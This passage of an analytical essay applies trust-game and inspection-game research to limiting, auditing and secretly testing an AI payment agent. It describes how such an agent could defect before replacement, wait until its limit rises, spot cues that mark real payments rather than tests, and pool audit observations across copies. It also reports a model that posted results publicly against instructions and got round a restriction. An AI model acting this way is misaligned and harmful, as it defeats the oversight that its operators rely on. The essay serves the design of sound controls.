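| Sender loses more from a default | 0.266 | 0.314 | No clear difference |
| Sender gains less from returned trust | 0.380 | 0.384 | No clear difference |
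| As above, and three receivers in eight always default | 0.130 | 0.012 | Higher earnings |

Gradual trust raised combined earnings in only one pair, where many receivers were certain to default. In that pair, most senders in the all-or-nothing game trusted nobody, while senders who could start small were willing to take a chance. In the basic game, enough receivers were reliable for senders to trust them fully from the start, so the rounds spent testing them at low trust were mostly wasted.

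These scores count a receiver's gain from defaulting as a benefit, which a company worried about theft would not do. Gradual trust was never clearly worse for senders' earnings alone, and it was clearly better in the game with the most defaulters. Senders also risked only a modest loss of points. The results are a good reason not to start the limit too low for an agent that is probably honest, but they do not show that a company should risk its main account to save time.

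The receivers' behaviour is more troubling. In the basic gradual game, human receivers returned trust in the first round 59% of the time when the sender's trust was low, 29% when it was medium and 24% when it was high. Many told the researchers afterwards that they had copied the reliable computer in the hope that the sender would trust them with more, which is the strategy of Sobel's enemy. These students had a few euros at stake and worked out the strategy within an hour or so.

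Receivers also tended to reciprocate high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game than in the gradual one. Kartal and colleagues suggest that testing people may signal that the sender expects them to default, which could make them less generous. It is an open question whether AI agents would respond similarly.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson studied a much shorter relationship in *Building rational cooperation on their own*. Two players met for two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round a player could keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. A total of ten tokens was divided between the rounds. In five sessions a computer chose the division at random. In three others each player proposed a division and the computer picked one of the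 two proposals.

Combined earnings were highest with about two thirds of the tokens in the second round, whether the computer or the players chose the split. With fewer tokens in the first round, players gave up less by cooperating at the start and had more to protect afterwards. But when too many tokens were moved, cooperation in the first round no longer predicted cooperation in the second well, because players who meant to defect later had more reason to cooperate at first.

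Players had to learn to start small. During the first six games of the twenty-game sessions, 61% of players put more tokens, on average, in the first round than in the second, and 36% put more in the second. By the last six games, 54% were starting small. Over the second half of these sessions, players who set their own stakes earned about 10% more than those whose stakes the computer set. The researchers think players read a sensible proposal as a sign of good intentions.

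The best division doubled the stakes between rounds, which is far faster than Hua and Watson's speed limit would usually allow. It worked because many people will cooperate with a stranger they expect to cooperate, even when defecting would earn them more. A company can rely on such goodwill in an AI agent only if it has some reason to think the agent shares it.

### Borrowers and sellers who cheat on the way out

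In bust-out fraud, a borrower builds up a credit line and then empties it. He might open a card with a limit of $1,000, use it for ordinary purchases, pay every bill on time and accept each increase the bank offers. When the limit reaches $20,000, he spends all of it and disappears. The fraud relies mainly on his good record, because that is why the bank raises the limit. He can sometimes take more than the limit by sending a worthless payment and spending the restored credit before the bank finds out.

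If a bank automatically raises credit limits after, say, six months without a missed payment, a borrower who plans to default can predict when his limit will rise. The bank cannot identify him by looking for missed payments, because he will not miss one until he defaults.

Online sellers may do something similar when they plan to leave a market. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, tracked sellers on eBay, where buyers leave public feedback. A seller's first negative rating hurt sales, which went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8%. Just before leaving the site, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Some may have stopped protecting a reputation they would soon no longer need. But some may instead have sent goods late or answered complaints badly because their business was already failing.

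### When the agent knows it is about to be replaced

The threat of losing future work deters an agent only while it has future work to lose. Suppose a theft is worth five years of work to the invoice agent, and the agent discounts future work at 10% a year. In an open-ended job it would stay honest. If it learns that a new model will replace it on 1 June, it does best to work honestly until 31 May and steal that day.

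The company might respond by cutting off the agent's access on 30 May. But then 30 May becomes the last day the agent can steal, and the same reasoning applies to it. If both sides know that the agent would steal on its last day, and both repeat this reasoning for each earlier day, the company won't trust the agent even on the first day. Uncertainty about motives can prevent this, as it did in the five-round example with the board, where even a bad candidate behaved well for three rounds.

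Kartal and colleagues explain that a known end also removes the case for raising the stakes step by step, because the value of the remaining relationship falls each round and the principal has less and less to offer in return for honesty. They cite an earlier experiment in which employers and workers knew how many rounds they would play. The successful relationships in that experiment began with high wages and high effort rather than building up gradually.

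A company could keep the date secret, as the researchers did by ending each game at random. This removes the obvious last day, though the agent may work out the date from internal emails or the developer's public notices. Even when the date is unpredictable, frequent replacement makes more agents dishonest. If the agent faces a steady risk of replacement, at a rate of 40% a year, its effective discount rate rises from 10% to 50%. A theft then has to be worth only two years of work to tempt it, where before it had to be worth ten. But frequent replacement also makes dishonest agents less patient. An agent for which a theft is worth twenty years of work now has a reason to act early unless the limit grows by more than 45% a year.

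This assumes that the agent minds being replaced. If it cares about some outcome in the world and expects the next model to share its goal, it can leave the betrayal to its successor. The safest course for the company is to lower the agent's limit before anyone announces the replacement, and to start the new model at a low limit regardless of how much trust the old one had earned.

### Progressive lending and stages of access

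Microcredit lenders, which serve poor borrowers, routinely use progressive lending, in which a borrower starts with a very small loan and can take a larger one after repaying it. The lender often knows little about the borrower and relies on the threat to stop lending. Critics usually argue that the first loans are too small to help. Kartal and colleagues knew of no field study showing that lenders' steep schedules are the best ones, so the popularity of these schedules is weak evidence that they strike the right balance.

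AI developers also extend trust in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI confines the model to isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. Once outsiders can use the model, OpenAI adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 says in its report on the policy, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that models in training have no access to the live internet, but staff can give models used internally access to the wider internet, workplace messages, code and the company's own infrastructure.

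This is a much bigger step than the one from a borrower's first loan to the second. A lender also spreads its money over many borrowers and can afford to lose some of it each year. A developer that releases a model serves copies of one system to all its users at once, so it can't spread its risk in the same way.

The reasons for moving up are different too. A borrower gets a larger loan because he repaid the last one, while OpenAI wants each step to be based on a wider body of evidence. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any training run of this kind on a frontier model. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI says it is working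 towards this.

OpenAI has also withdrawn access it had given a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which a limited group of staff used under monitoring. The model did things that OpenAI had not predicted from its existing tests. For example, it published some results on a public site despite instructions to post them only internally. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole task. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

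Limited access worked here, since the failures were found while few people were using the model. But this model was over-persistent, and in one case it openly told its user that it was getting round a restriction. A model waiting for wider access would have had strong reason to avoid such behaviour. The episode is therefore good evidence that staged access can catch reckless systems, but it provides little evidence about whether staged access can catch systems that wait to defect.

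Lowering the limit again also puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. The pause lasted eleven days, according to IT之家. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common industry standards. A developer whose rivals are not pausing is strongly tempted to treat doubtful evidence as good enough.

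### Choosing when the limit rises

The company could raise its agent's limit on a timetable or wait for evidence. A timetable is simple, but an agent waiting to defect can earn each rise by behaving well until the date arrives. Waiting for evidence is better only if such an agent could not produce the evidence in the same way. Another thousand correct payments would not meet that condition. How much a clean record proves depends largely on the kinds of test it includes.

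Better detection is a valid reason to raise the limit. If the company learns to find thefts within one day instead of three, it can triple the daily total without increasing its exposure. A thief gains nothing by waiting for such a rise, so the speed limit does not apply to it, and the company does not have to judge the agent's motives. Rises that increase the exposure need much stronger justification.

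The company must also decide whether to announce planned rises in the limit. Keeping a rise secret removes the reason to wait only if the agent does not expect one. Suppose the agent has noticed that each year there is a one in ten chance that the company will multiply the agent's limit by ten. The expected limit next year is then 1.9 times the present one, far above the 1.05 at which the agent with r at 10% and x at 20 would act now. An agent could form such an expectation without seeing any schedule if it had read about how companies usually treat successful software.

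Announcing a slow schedule for raising the limit can work better than secrecy if the agent believes the schedule. The agent may doubt it because, as in Hua and Watson's model, the company will want to speed up as soon as the early results look good. The company could make the schedule more believable by requiring approval for any change from someone outside the team that benefits from the agent. But it should be free to lower the limit without notice, because an agent that knows its limit will fall next week has a reason to defect this week.

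Finally, the company can set a ceiling that it will never raise. Once a bad agent reaches that ceiling, it can't get a larger payoff by waiting, so it has no reason to delay if it discounts the future at all and cares only about the betrayal. An agent with unlimited patience might never act, which would be just as good for the company. The ceiling has to be low enough for the company to survive a betrayal there, because agents that have waited are most likely to betray it at that point.

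OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 uses a movable ceiling. According to Anews, developers would agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities and would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going further. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. A movable ceiling gives up less of the technology's value than a permanent one, but a system that expects the ceiling to rise can still wait until then to defect. For the invoice agent, the company could fix the $30,000 exposure limit permanently and raise the daily total only as detection improves. Any payment that would exceed either limit would go to a person, even after ten years without an error.

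## Choosing how often to test and what to announce

Once the company has capped the agent's payments, it knows roughly how much a theft could cost. It still has to decide how many tests and audits to run so that the agent would expect to lose by stealing.

### The break-even test share

Stealing pays when the agent's expected gain, (1 − c) × G, is more than its expected loss, c × L. If the company uses only tests, and they look exactly like real payments, the agent's chance of getting caught, c, is simply the test share, h. Stealing then does not pay as long as

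(1 − h) × G ≤ h × L,

which rearranges to

h ≥ G / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even test share. Suppose the agent values stolen money at face value and loses the equivalent of $45,000 if the company catches it. If the most it can steal is $5,000, the break-even share is 5,000 / (5,000 + 45,000), or 10%. If it could steal $405,000, the share would be 405,000 / (405,000 + 45,000), or 90%.

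The workload grows even faster than these percentages suggest. At break-even, the number of tests for each real payment is G / L, so it rises in direct proportion to what the agent could gain:

| Gain (G), with L at 45,000 | Break-even test share | Tests for every 100 real payments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 11 |
| 45,000 | 50% | 100 |
| 405,000 | 90% | 900 |
| 4,455,000 | 99% | 9,900 |

A company that makes a hundred large payments a month could add eleven fake ones without much trouble. Nine hundred would overwhelm its accounts department, and an agent that knew the size of the business would have reason to suspect that many were tests. Hidden tests therefore depend on limited stakes, because without a cap on G the company would need more tests than it could plausibly stage.

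They also depend on the agent having something to lose. If L were 5,000 instead of 45,000, a possible theft of $5,000 would require a test share of 50%. If L were zero, the required share would be 100%, which would leave the agent no useful work to do. At any lower share, the agent would try to steal every time, because it would lose nothing by failing a test and would profit whenever the payment was real. Tests might still catch such an agent, but the company can't rely on them to deter it.

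The company needs a generous margin for error. If it thinks L is 45,000 but the true figure is 15,000, it needs 25% tests instead of 10%. It needs an even higher share if the agent can sometimes recognise a test.

### How often to audit

Audits follow nearly the same rule. Let a be the share of real payments that the company audits, and d the chance that an audit of a stolen payment finds the theft. The chance of catching a theft is then a × d, and stealing does not pay as long as

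a ≥ G / (d × (G + L)).

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) derives the same expression for an inspector and a possible offender, with a fine in place of L. If audits find four thefts in five, the company must audit 12.5% of payments to deter a $5,000 theft. For a $405,000 theft the formula gives 112.5%, so even auditing every payment would not deter it.

This assumes that the company takes back whatever the agent stole. If the agent keeps its gain even when caught, the required audit rate rises to G / (d × L). Even with perfect audits, no rate would then deter a theft worth more than $45,000 to the agent.

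The audit rate should rise with the size of the payment. Suppose a company has no payment limit, its audits are perfect and it can always recover stolen money. In a typical month it makes 1,000 payments of $300 and 20 of $45,000. The break-even audit rate, at which theft stops being worthwhile, is 0.66% for the small payments and 50% for the large ones. Auditing each kind at its break-even rate takes about 17 audits a month and deters theft of both. Auditing 10% of all payments takes 102 audits and still leaves the large ones worth stealing.

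The agent cannot get round this by stealing many small payments. If it took 150 payments of $300, or $45,000 in total, the company would have a 63% chance of auditing at least one of them. That is more than the 50% needed to deter a single theft of $45,000.

Audits also reduce the number of tests the company needs. If they catch 20% of thefts, the company can deter a theft of $45,000 with 60 tests for every 100 real payments. Without audits, it would need 100 tests.

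### Why neither side can settle on a fixed plan

These formulas give the rate of checking at which the agent would stop stealing, but the company also has to want to keep checking that often. Game theorists study this conflict with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to break the rules, each without knowing the other's choice.

Suppose an audit costs the company $500 and always finds any theft that has happened. A caught theft costs another $1,000 to clear up, and an uncaught theft costs $5,000.

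| | Agent pays honestly | Agent steals |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Company loses 500, agent gets 0 | Company loses 1,500, agent loses 45,000 |
| Company does not audit | Both get 0 | Company loses 5,000, agent gains 5,000 |

If the company always audited, the agent would never steal, and the company would waste $500 on each audit. If it then stopped auditing, the agent would start stealing, and the company would want to audit again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side could always do better by switching.

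The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random and neither could do better by changing its odds. The company audits 10% of payments, which leaves the agent indifferent between stealing and paying honestly. The agent steals one payment in eight, which leaves the company indifferent between auditing and not auditing. The company loses an average of $625 per payment.

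Harsher punishment would not reduce theft in this equilibrium. If L rose from 45,000 to 95,000, the company would cut its audits from 10% to 5%, and the agent would still steal one payment in eight. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to Tsebelis, who argued that the size of a penalty affects how often authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate.

### Committing to a rate in public

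The company does much better if it can bind itself to an audit rate. Michael Maschler showed this for inspectors in 1966, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) extended the result to cases with several violations of different value. The inspector publicly commits to a probability of inspection, decides each case at random, and keeps the outcome hidden until the other party has acted.

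In the example, the company would announce a rate slightly above 10%. The agent would then do better by paying honestly every time, and the company's cost would fall from $625 per payment to just over $50. The audit rate is almost the same as before, but the company can no longer respond to an honest agent by cutting back on audits, so the agent has no reason to test whether it has.

The company must not let the agent see that audits are running out. In von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections, too few to cover the whole period, and the other party can count them. With public commitment, the other party obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them freely afterwards.

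Suppose the company has one audit to use over ten weekly payments, and the agent is looking for a chance to steal $5,000 once. By von Stengel's formula, the company should audit the first payment with a probability of 1 in 19 and raise that probability each week until it uses the audit. The agent stays honest until the audit has been used, then steals the next payment. It has a 47% chance of getting that opportunity.

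If the company instead makes a separate 10% draw each week, it still does one audit on average, but the agent cannot rule out an audit in any week. The budget becomes less predictable, because there is about a 26% chance that the company pays for two or more audits in the ten weeks.

Full compliance also requires the agent to know the announced rate, believe it, weigh the possible gain against the possible loss, and act on the result. An agent that ignored small risks, or thought the company was bluffing, might steal anyway. The company must also estimate G and L well enough to pick the right rate.

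Guessing too low is much more expensive than guessing too high. If the company announced 9% in the example, the agent would steal at every opportunity, at an average cost of $4,685 per payment. If it announced 20%, the agent would stay honest and the company would spend $100 per payment on audits.

### When an audit is certain but punishment is not

Governments have tried different inspection rates and schedules on people, and several of these trials had control groups. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes one of the largest, in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. After the villages had won funding but before they started building, Olken's survey staff told a randomly chosen group of them that government auditors would certainly come. A letter from the audit agency confirmed this about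 two months later.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used, and surveyors checked local prices and wages. Olken also had four short test roads built to find out how much material is normally lost without theft. The missing spending was the gap between what a village reported spending and what the road should have cost. It averaged 27.7% in villages without the promise of an audit and 19.2% in villages with it.

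This is a useful reduction, but nearly a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as missing receipts or a failure to seek competing bids. These findings rarely proved theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In the terms used above, a was 1 but d and L were both low.

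Audits seem to have worked better where the punishment was likely to be heavier. The auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and the village head could lose votes as a result. Olken estimated that only about 6% of spending was missing in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years.

Some of the corruption may also have moved to where the auditors did not look. They examined the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it, and project officials' relatives got more of the jobs in audited villages. Olken notes that this could have innocent explanations. A company that audits only its agent's payments should expect similar shifts, perhaps towards the choice of supplier or the terms of a contract.

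### When people can predict the inspection

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep particle pollution below national limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites take a reading only every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

The air around these sites was 1.6% more polluted on days without monitoring. The gap was above 7% when the county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual standard, and close to zero after a period of clean air. Zou found no gap around sites that took readings every day, and the gap disappeared where a site closed. Local governments probably contributed to the gap, because they were about 10% more likely to issue warnings asking residents to cut pollution on monitoring days.

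Monitoring one day in six would be enough to deter the invoice agent from a $5,000 theft if the company chose the days at random, because the chance of monitoring on any day would be about 17%. With a published calendar at the same average rate, the chance is 100% on one day and zero on the next five, so the calendar deters the agent only on the monitored day.

An experiment in Chile directly compared predictable and unpredictable inspections. Each September the government bans the sale of hake, an overfished species, while the fish breed. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) worked with the national fisheries service to vary inspections at random across 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. A vendor caught selling hake faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Mystery shoppers also tried to buy hake, to measure sales that the inspectors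 missed.

Unpredictable visits cut the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had neither inspections nor a public information campaign. Visits on a regular schedule cut it by 6 points, which could have been chance. Vendors appear to have learned the schedule, since they sold more hake at the markets and on the weekdays that inspectors did not visit. This evidence is weaker, because the inspectors chose which market in a circuit to visit.

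More frequent visits did no better. Sales fell by 16 points in circuits visited once a week and by 7 points in those visited twice, though this difference could also be due to chance. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that vendors learned more about how the inspectors worked from each visit. Some hid the fish in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, because inspectors were lenient about frozen hake. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls that still sold hake in inspected areas were using one of these tricks.

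The break-even formula counts each extra check only as another chance to catch the agent, but the agent can also learn from a check how to avoid the next one. For example, if the company always audits by calling the supplier at the number on the invoice, an agent that sees enough audits may learn to give a false number. The company should vary its methods and keep the details of each audit from the agent.

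### Police checkpoints in Rajasthan

Drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan adapted in a similar way. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) compares two ways of placing roadside checks for drunk drivers. Some police stations always held checks at the spot their chief thought best for catching them, while others moved their checks at random among the best three. Of the 183 stations, 123 took part in the campaign and the rest served as a comparison group, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that supported the work.

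Across the stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%. Nearly all the improvement came from the moving checkpoints, where accidents fell by 29% and deaths by 30%. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. Drivers could avoid them by taking another road, and the police had chosen the alternative roads as the next most likely places to find these drivers.

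At fixed checkpoints, officers caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the checks became more frequent, but the accident figures gave little evidence that drunk driving was falling. Relying on the number of drivers caught would therefore have misled the police. A company whose auditors find fewer and fewer thefts has the same problem, and needs a separate measure of its losses, such as complaints from unpaid suppliers.

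The moving checkpoints were still predictable in their timing, since they all ran between 7 and 10 in the evening. Daytime accidents rose in the areas with moving checkpoints during the campaign, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that some determined drinkers may have started earlier in the day.

All these studies concern inspections of real conduct. There is less field evidence on staged tests, but an earlier trial with the same police force is encouraging. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that only two reforms had robust effects: training and decoy visits, a form of staged test.

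### Drawing the numbers

The company should use software to make a separate random draw for each payment. People trying to choose at random tend to avoid picking the same thing twice in a row, and they may favour quiet days or suppliers who answer the telephone. Neither the agent nor the team that depends on its work should be able to see or change the draws.

The company can wait until the agent has completed a payment before making the draw that decides whether to audit it. Until then nobody knows whether an audit will happen, so nothing can leak. Tests are harder to keep secret because someone has to invent the supplier and prepare the invoice first. The company should limit how many people know about each test and keep the plans out of any mailbox or folder the agent can read.

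To reach a test share of 10%, the company needs an average of one test for every nine real payments. It should schedule these tests at random rather than after every ninth payment. For example, it could give each real payment a one-in-nine chance of triggering a test, and then send the test invoice after a random delay.

An outside auditor could keep the records and confirm each year that the company ran as many tests as it promised. The auditor should publish only the totals, because a list of past tests would help the agent work out what the next one might look like.

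### What to tell the agent

The company should tell the agent that it runs tests and audits, and that their rate rises with the amount at stake and will not fall below a stated minimum. It should keep the individual draws and the design of the tests secret. If its best estimate of the break-even rate is 10%, it might announce a minimum of 20% to allow for error.

The agent also has to believe the announcement. In Indonesia, auditors visited one village in each subdistrict early on, mainly to prove that the threat of an audit was real. Villages that received this early audit as well as the final one had no less money missing than those still waiting for their only audit, so most of the audits' effect seems to have come from the threat.

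Duflo and colleagues used a model fitted to their data to simulate the police announcing a campaign. Given what drivers in Rajasthan believed at the time, the announcement would have had a moderate effect. If drivers had already known from experience how the police ran such campaigns, it would have ended drunk driving throughout the campaign and afterwards. The police did not try this, but the simulation suggests that a company should build a record of keeping its promises before it relies on an announcement alone.

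Bluffing is risky for the same reason. If the company promises 20% and delivers 2%, an agent with access to payment records may notice how few suppliers receive a call. It would then have reason to doubt any later promise.

Announcing the rate also makes the test results less informative. An agent that expects enough tests will pass all of them whether it is honest or merely deterred, so the results cannot be used to tell which it is. To find out, the company can run some unannounced tests while the payment limit is still low. An agent that thinks nobody is checking has less reason to hold back from stealing, though the company may need many tests to catch an agent that rarely steals.

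### How patterns leak

The test share has to be high enough on every kind of occasion the agent can tell apart. Suppose 20% of large payments are tests, twice the break-even share, but the company runs all the tests in the last month of each quarter. If large payments arrive evenly through the year, tests make up 60% of them in that month and none in the other two, so an agent that notices the pattern will steal in a month without tests, such as January.

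The same thing can happen if the company tests only new suppliers, only payments in dollars, or only on weekdays when the test team is at work. Before testing starts, the company should list everything the agent can observe about a payment and check that the share of tests stays above break-even in each group. The share has to be higher in groups where the agent could steal more, such as suppliers with unusually large invoices.

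Information can also spread between agents. In Chile, 4% of vendors in uninspected markets near inspected ones hid or froze their hake, while no vendors did so in uninspected markets further away. Copies of an AI agent that share a memory or a message channel could pass on such information faster. If fifty copies each see two audits a month, together they see a hundred, which may be enough to work out a schedule that no single copy could detect. Keeping audit records out of their shared memory would slow this.

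### What testing costs

The cost of checking can rise more slowly than the number of checks. The EPA put the annual cost of a particle monitoring site at about $21,000 with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily readings, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. A company that has built a system for staging invoices may likewise be able to add more at little extra cost, although each one still has to look real.

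In Indonesia, the extra audits cost $335 per village and reduced theft by $468. The company can make the same comparison for its own audits. It should include the time staff spend dealing with invented suppliers and removing test payments from the accounts, as well as any delay to real payments.

The company should also compare the cost of testing the agent with the cost of having a person check the payment instead. Suppose a test costs $50, a person can check a payment properly for $40, and L, the amount the agent stands to lose, is 45,000. Deterring the theft of a $5,000 payment takes about one test for every nine real payments, which adds less than $6 to the cost of each. Deterring the theft of a $405,000 payment takes nine tests, which cost $450. The two methods cost the same for a $36,000 payment, and above that it is cheaper to have a person check every payment. If L were only 4,500,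 a person would be cheaper for any payment above $3,600.

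## Making tests hard to tell from real occasions

The break-even test share applies only if the agent cannot tell a test from a real payment, and it will probably notice some differences. The suppliers invented for tests may all have new websites, or a real invoice may mention a delivery that the agent helped to arrange. Even a rare clue can make stealing worthwhile when it appears.

### What a clue is worth to the agent

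Suppose some feature of an invoice, or cue, is k times as common on real occasions as in tests. Before the agent sees the cue, the odds that an occasion is real are (1 − h) to h. Under Bayes' rule, seeing the cue multiplies those odds by k. If the company relies on tests alone, stealing then pays when

k(1 − h) / h > L / G.

In the earlier example, the agent could steal $5,000 and would lose the equivalent of $45,000 if caught, so L / G is 9 and the break-even share is 10%. At that share, the odds that a payment is real are 9 to 1, so any cue with a k above 1 makes stealing worthwhile on the payments where it appears. The same is true for any values of G and L, because (1 − h) / h always equals L / G at the break-even share.

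A higher test share gives the company some protection. To deter an agent that has seen the cue, h must be at least kG / (kG + L), and the number of tests for each real payment rises in direct proportion to k:

| How many times as common the cue is on real payments (k) | Test share needed | Tests for every 100 real payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% | 11 |
| 2 | 18% | 22 |
| 10 | 53% | 111 |
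| 50 | 85% | 556 |

Weak cues can also combine to make stealing worthwhile. If half of all large payments are tests, a cue with a k of 4 is not enough, because the threshold is 9. But two independent cues of that strength multiply the odds by 16 when they appear together, so the agent would steal.

### Safe to steal on one payment in twenty

Now suppose the company tests far more than it seems to need to, so that half of the occasions are tests, and L is still nine times G. One cue appears on 5% of real payments and 0.1% of tests, so k is 50. Most of the time the agent does not see the cue, and it stays honest because the payment is about as likely to be a test as to be real. When it does see the cue, the payment is real 98% of the time, so its expected gain from stealing $5,000 is about $4,900 and its expected loss is about $880.

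If the company makes 100 large payments a month, about five carry the cue, while a test with the cue appears once every ten months. An agent that stole whenever it saw the cue would complete 50 thefts, on average, before a test caught it.

A standard measure of how well the tests are disguised would not reveal this problem. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real occasion, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A detector that relied on this cue would score

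0.5 + (0.05 − 0.001) / 2 ≈ 0.52.

This score shows that the company's tests are almost impossible to recognise on average, but the agent can wait to defect until it sees one of the few payments that it is sure are real.

The score would be the same if the cue appeared on 5% of tests and 0.1% of real payments instead. Some tests would then look fake, but this would do the company almost no harm. The agent would behave well on the payments that looked fake, and the odds that any other payment was real would still be only slightly better than even. With these values of h, G and L, the tests would still deter the agent even if it could recognise eight out of every nine, provided that no real payment looked like a test.

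So the company can tolerate many unconvincing tests but only a few payments that are unmistakably real. Test designers naturally look for signs of fakery in the tests, but they also need to check for real payments that no test has resembled.

Counting cues in the tests is a poor substitute. If a cue appears in none of 300 tests, its true rate in tests could still be anywhere from zero to about 1%, a range that in this example includes both safe and unsafe designs. Looking for cues in the real payments is easier, because the company can rank the payments by how confidently a detector classifies them as real and have someone read the highest-ranked ones.

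Once the company has found a cue, it may be able to deter the agent easily by putting the cue into more of its existing tests. With a test share of 50%, the company needs k to be no more than 9, so the cue has to appear in about six tests per thousand instead of one. Raising the test share to 85% would also deter the agent, but would take more than five tests for every real payment. If nobody can fake the cue, the company can audit the payments that carry it. Auditing one in twelve of them would be enough here if audits always find a theft and the company gets the money back.

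The agent doesn't know k, and it can't work k out by counting unless someone tells it which past payments were tests. It has to judge which features would be hard to fake. A cautious agent might pass up many safe opportunities to defect, but the company can't know how cautious its agent is.

### How people stage tests

Police forces have long staged tests of their officers. In an integrity test, an undercover officer might hand in a wallet containing a known amount of cash, and investigators later check how much of it the officer on duty recorded. The New York Police Department has used such tests since the 1990s. It tests some officers at random and others because of complaints against them. A targeted test usually recreates the circumstances of the alleged misconduct, so an officer suspected of stealing during searches might get a seemingly routine call to a flat where investigators have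 left money and hidden cameras.

The most convincing stings contain little that is false. When authorities send a teenager into a shop to buy cigarettes, the teenager, the money and the cigarettes are real, and only the purpose of the visit is hidden. The mystery shoppers who asked for hake in Chile had the same advantage. The decoys in Rajasthan had a harder job because they had to invent the crimes they reported to the police, and a few searching questions might have exposed them.

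The company could apply this by asking a real supplier to help. The supplier would send a genuine invoice for goods it had actually delivered, along with a request to change its bank details to an account the company controls. The agent could check the supplier's history, website and delivery record and find nothing wrong. The company could not do this often, because each test would make the supplier less willing to help again and add another person who knows about the tests.

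Stings also have to offer a plausible temptation. A bribe ten times the usual size looks like a test, and pressing a bribe on a reluctant officer reveals little about what he would do unprompted. Police forces have to avoid entrapment too, because in many countries it can cause a prosecution to fail.

Airports test baggage screeners every day with threat image projection, in which software in an X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener looks at the bag again without it. Real bombs are so rare that nearly every bomb a screener sees is a test.

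This system tests attention and skill, not honesty, but poor disguise can make its results misleading too. If the software places a pistol where no pistol would fit, screeners may learn to spot the mistake instead of the pistol. They would then score well on the tests without getting better at finding real weapons. Immediate feedback makes this more likely. The feedback is worth that risk when the aim is to train people, but a company that tests its agent for theft should not tell it afterwards which invoices were fake.

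### Volkswagen's cars recognised the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a system that could detect when it was being tested. US regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and applied the full emissions controls only when these matched the laboratory test. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* cites the US finding that the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide in real driving.

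Drivers hardly ever turn the steering wheel when a car is on rollers, so this cue made k enormous. More frequent laboratory tests would have made no difference. The case shows that a system can tell a standard test from real use while understanding very little. It is not evidence that a machine will learn to cheat by itself, because engineers wrote the rule deliberately.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. Regulators followed up with their own tests, and Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015.

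Since September 2017, the European Union has required new car models to pass an emissions test on the road as well as one in the laboratory. The road test is less precise, but it is much harder for a car's software to recognise. The drive lasts between 90 and 120 minutes and includes town streets, country roads and motorways. Results vary more than in the laboratory because traffic, weather and hills differ from one trip to the next, and the first version of the rules allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

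A road test is close to an audit because someone measures the car during normal use. Regulators can safely do this because one journey with high emissions does very little harm. The company can likewise test the agent with real payments small enough to lose, but it should not give the agent a chance to empty the main account just to see whether it would.

### Building tests from real work

Many tests of AI models are easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional tests as evaluations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

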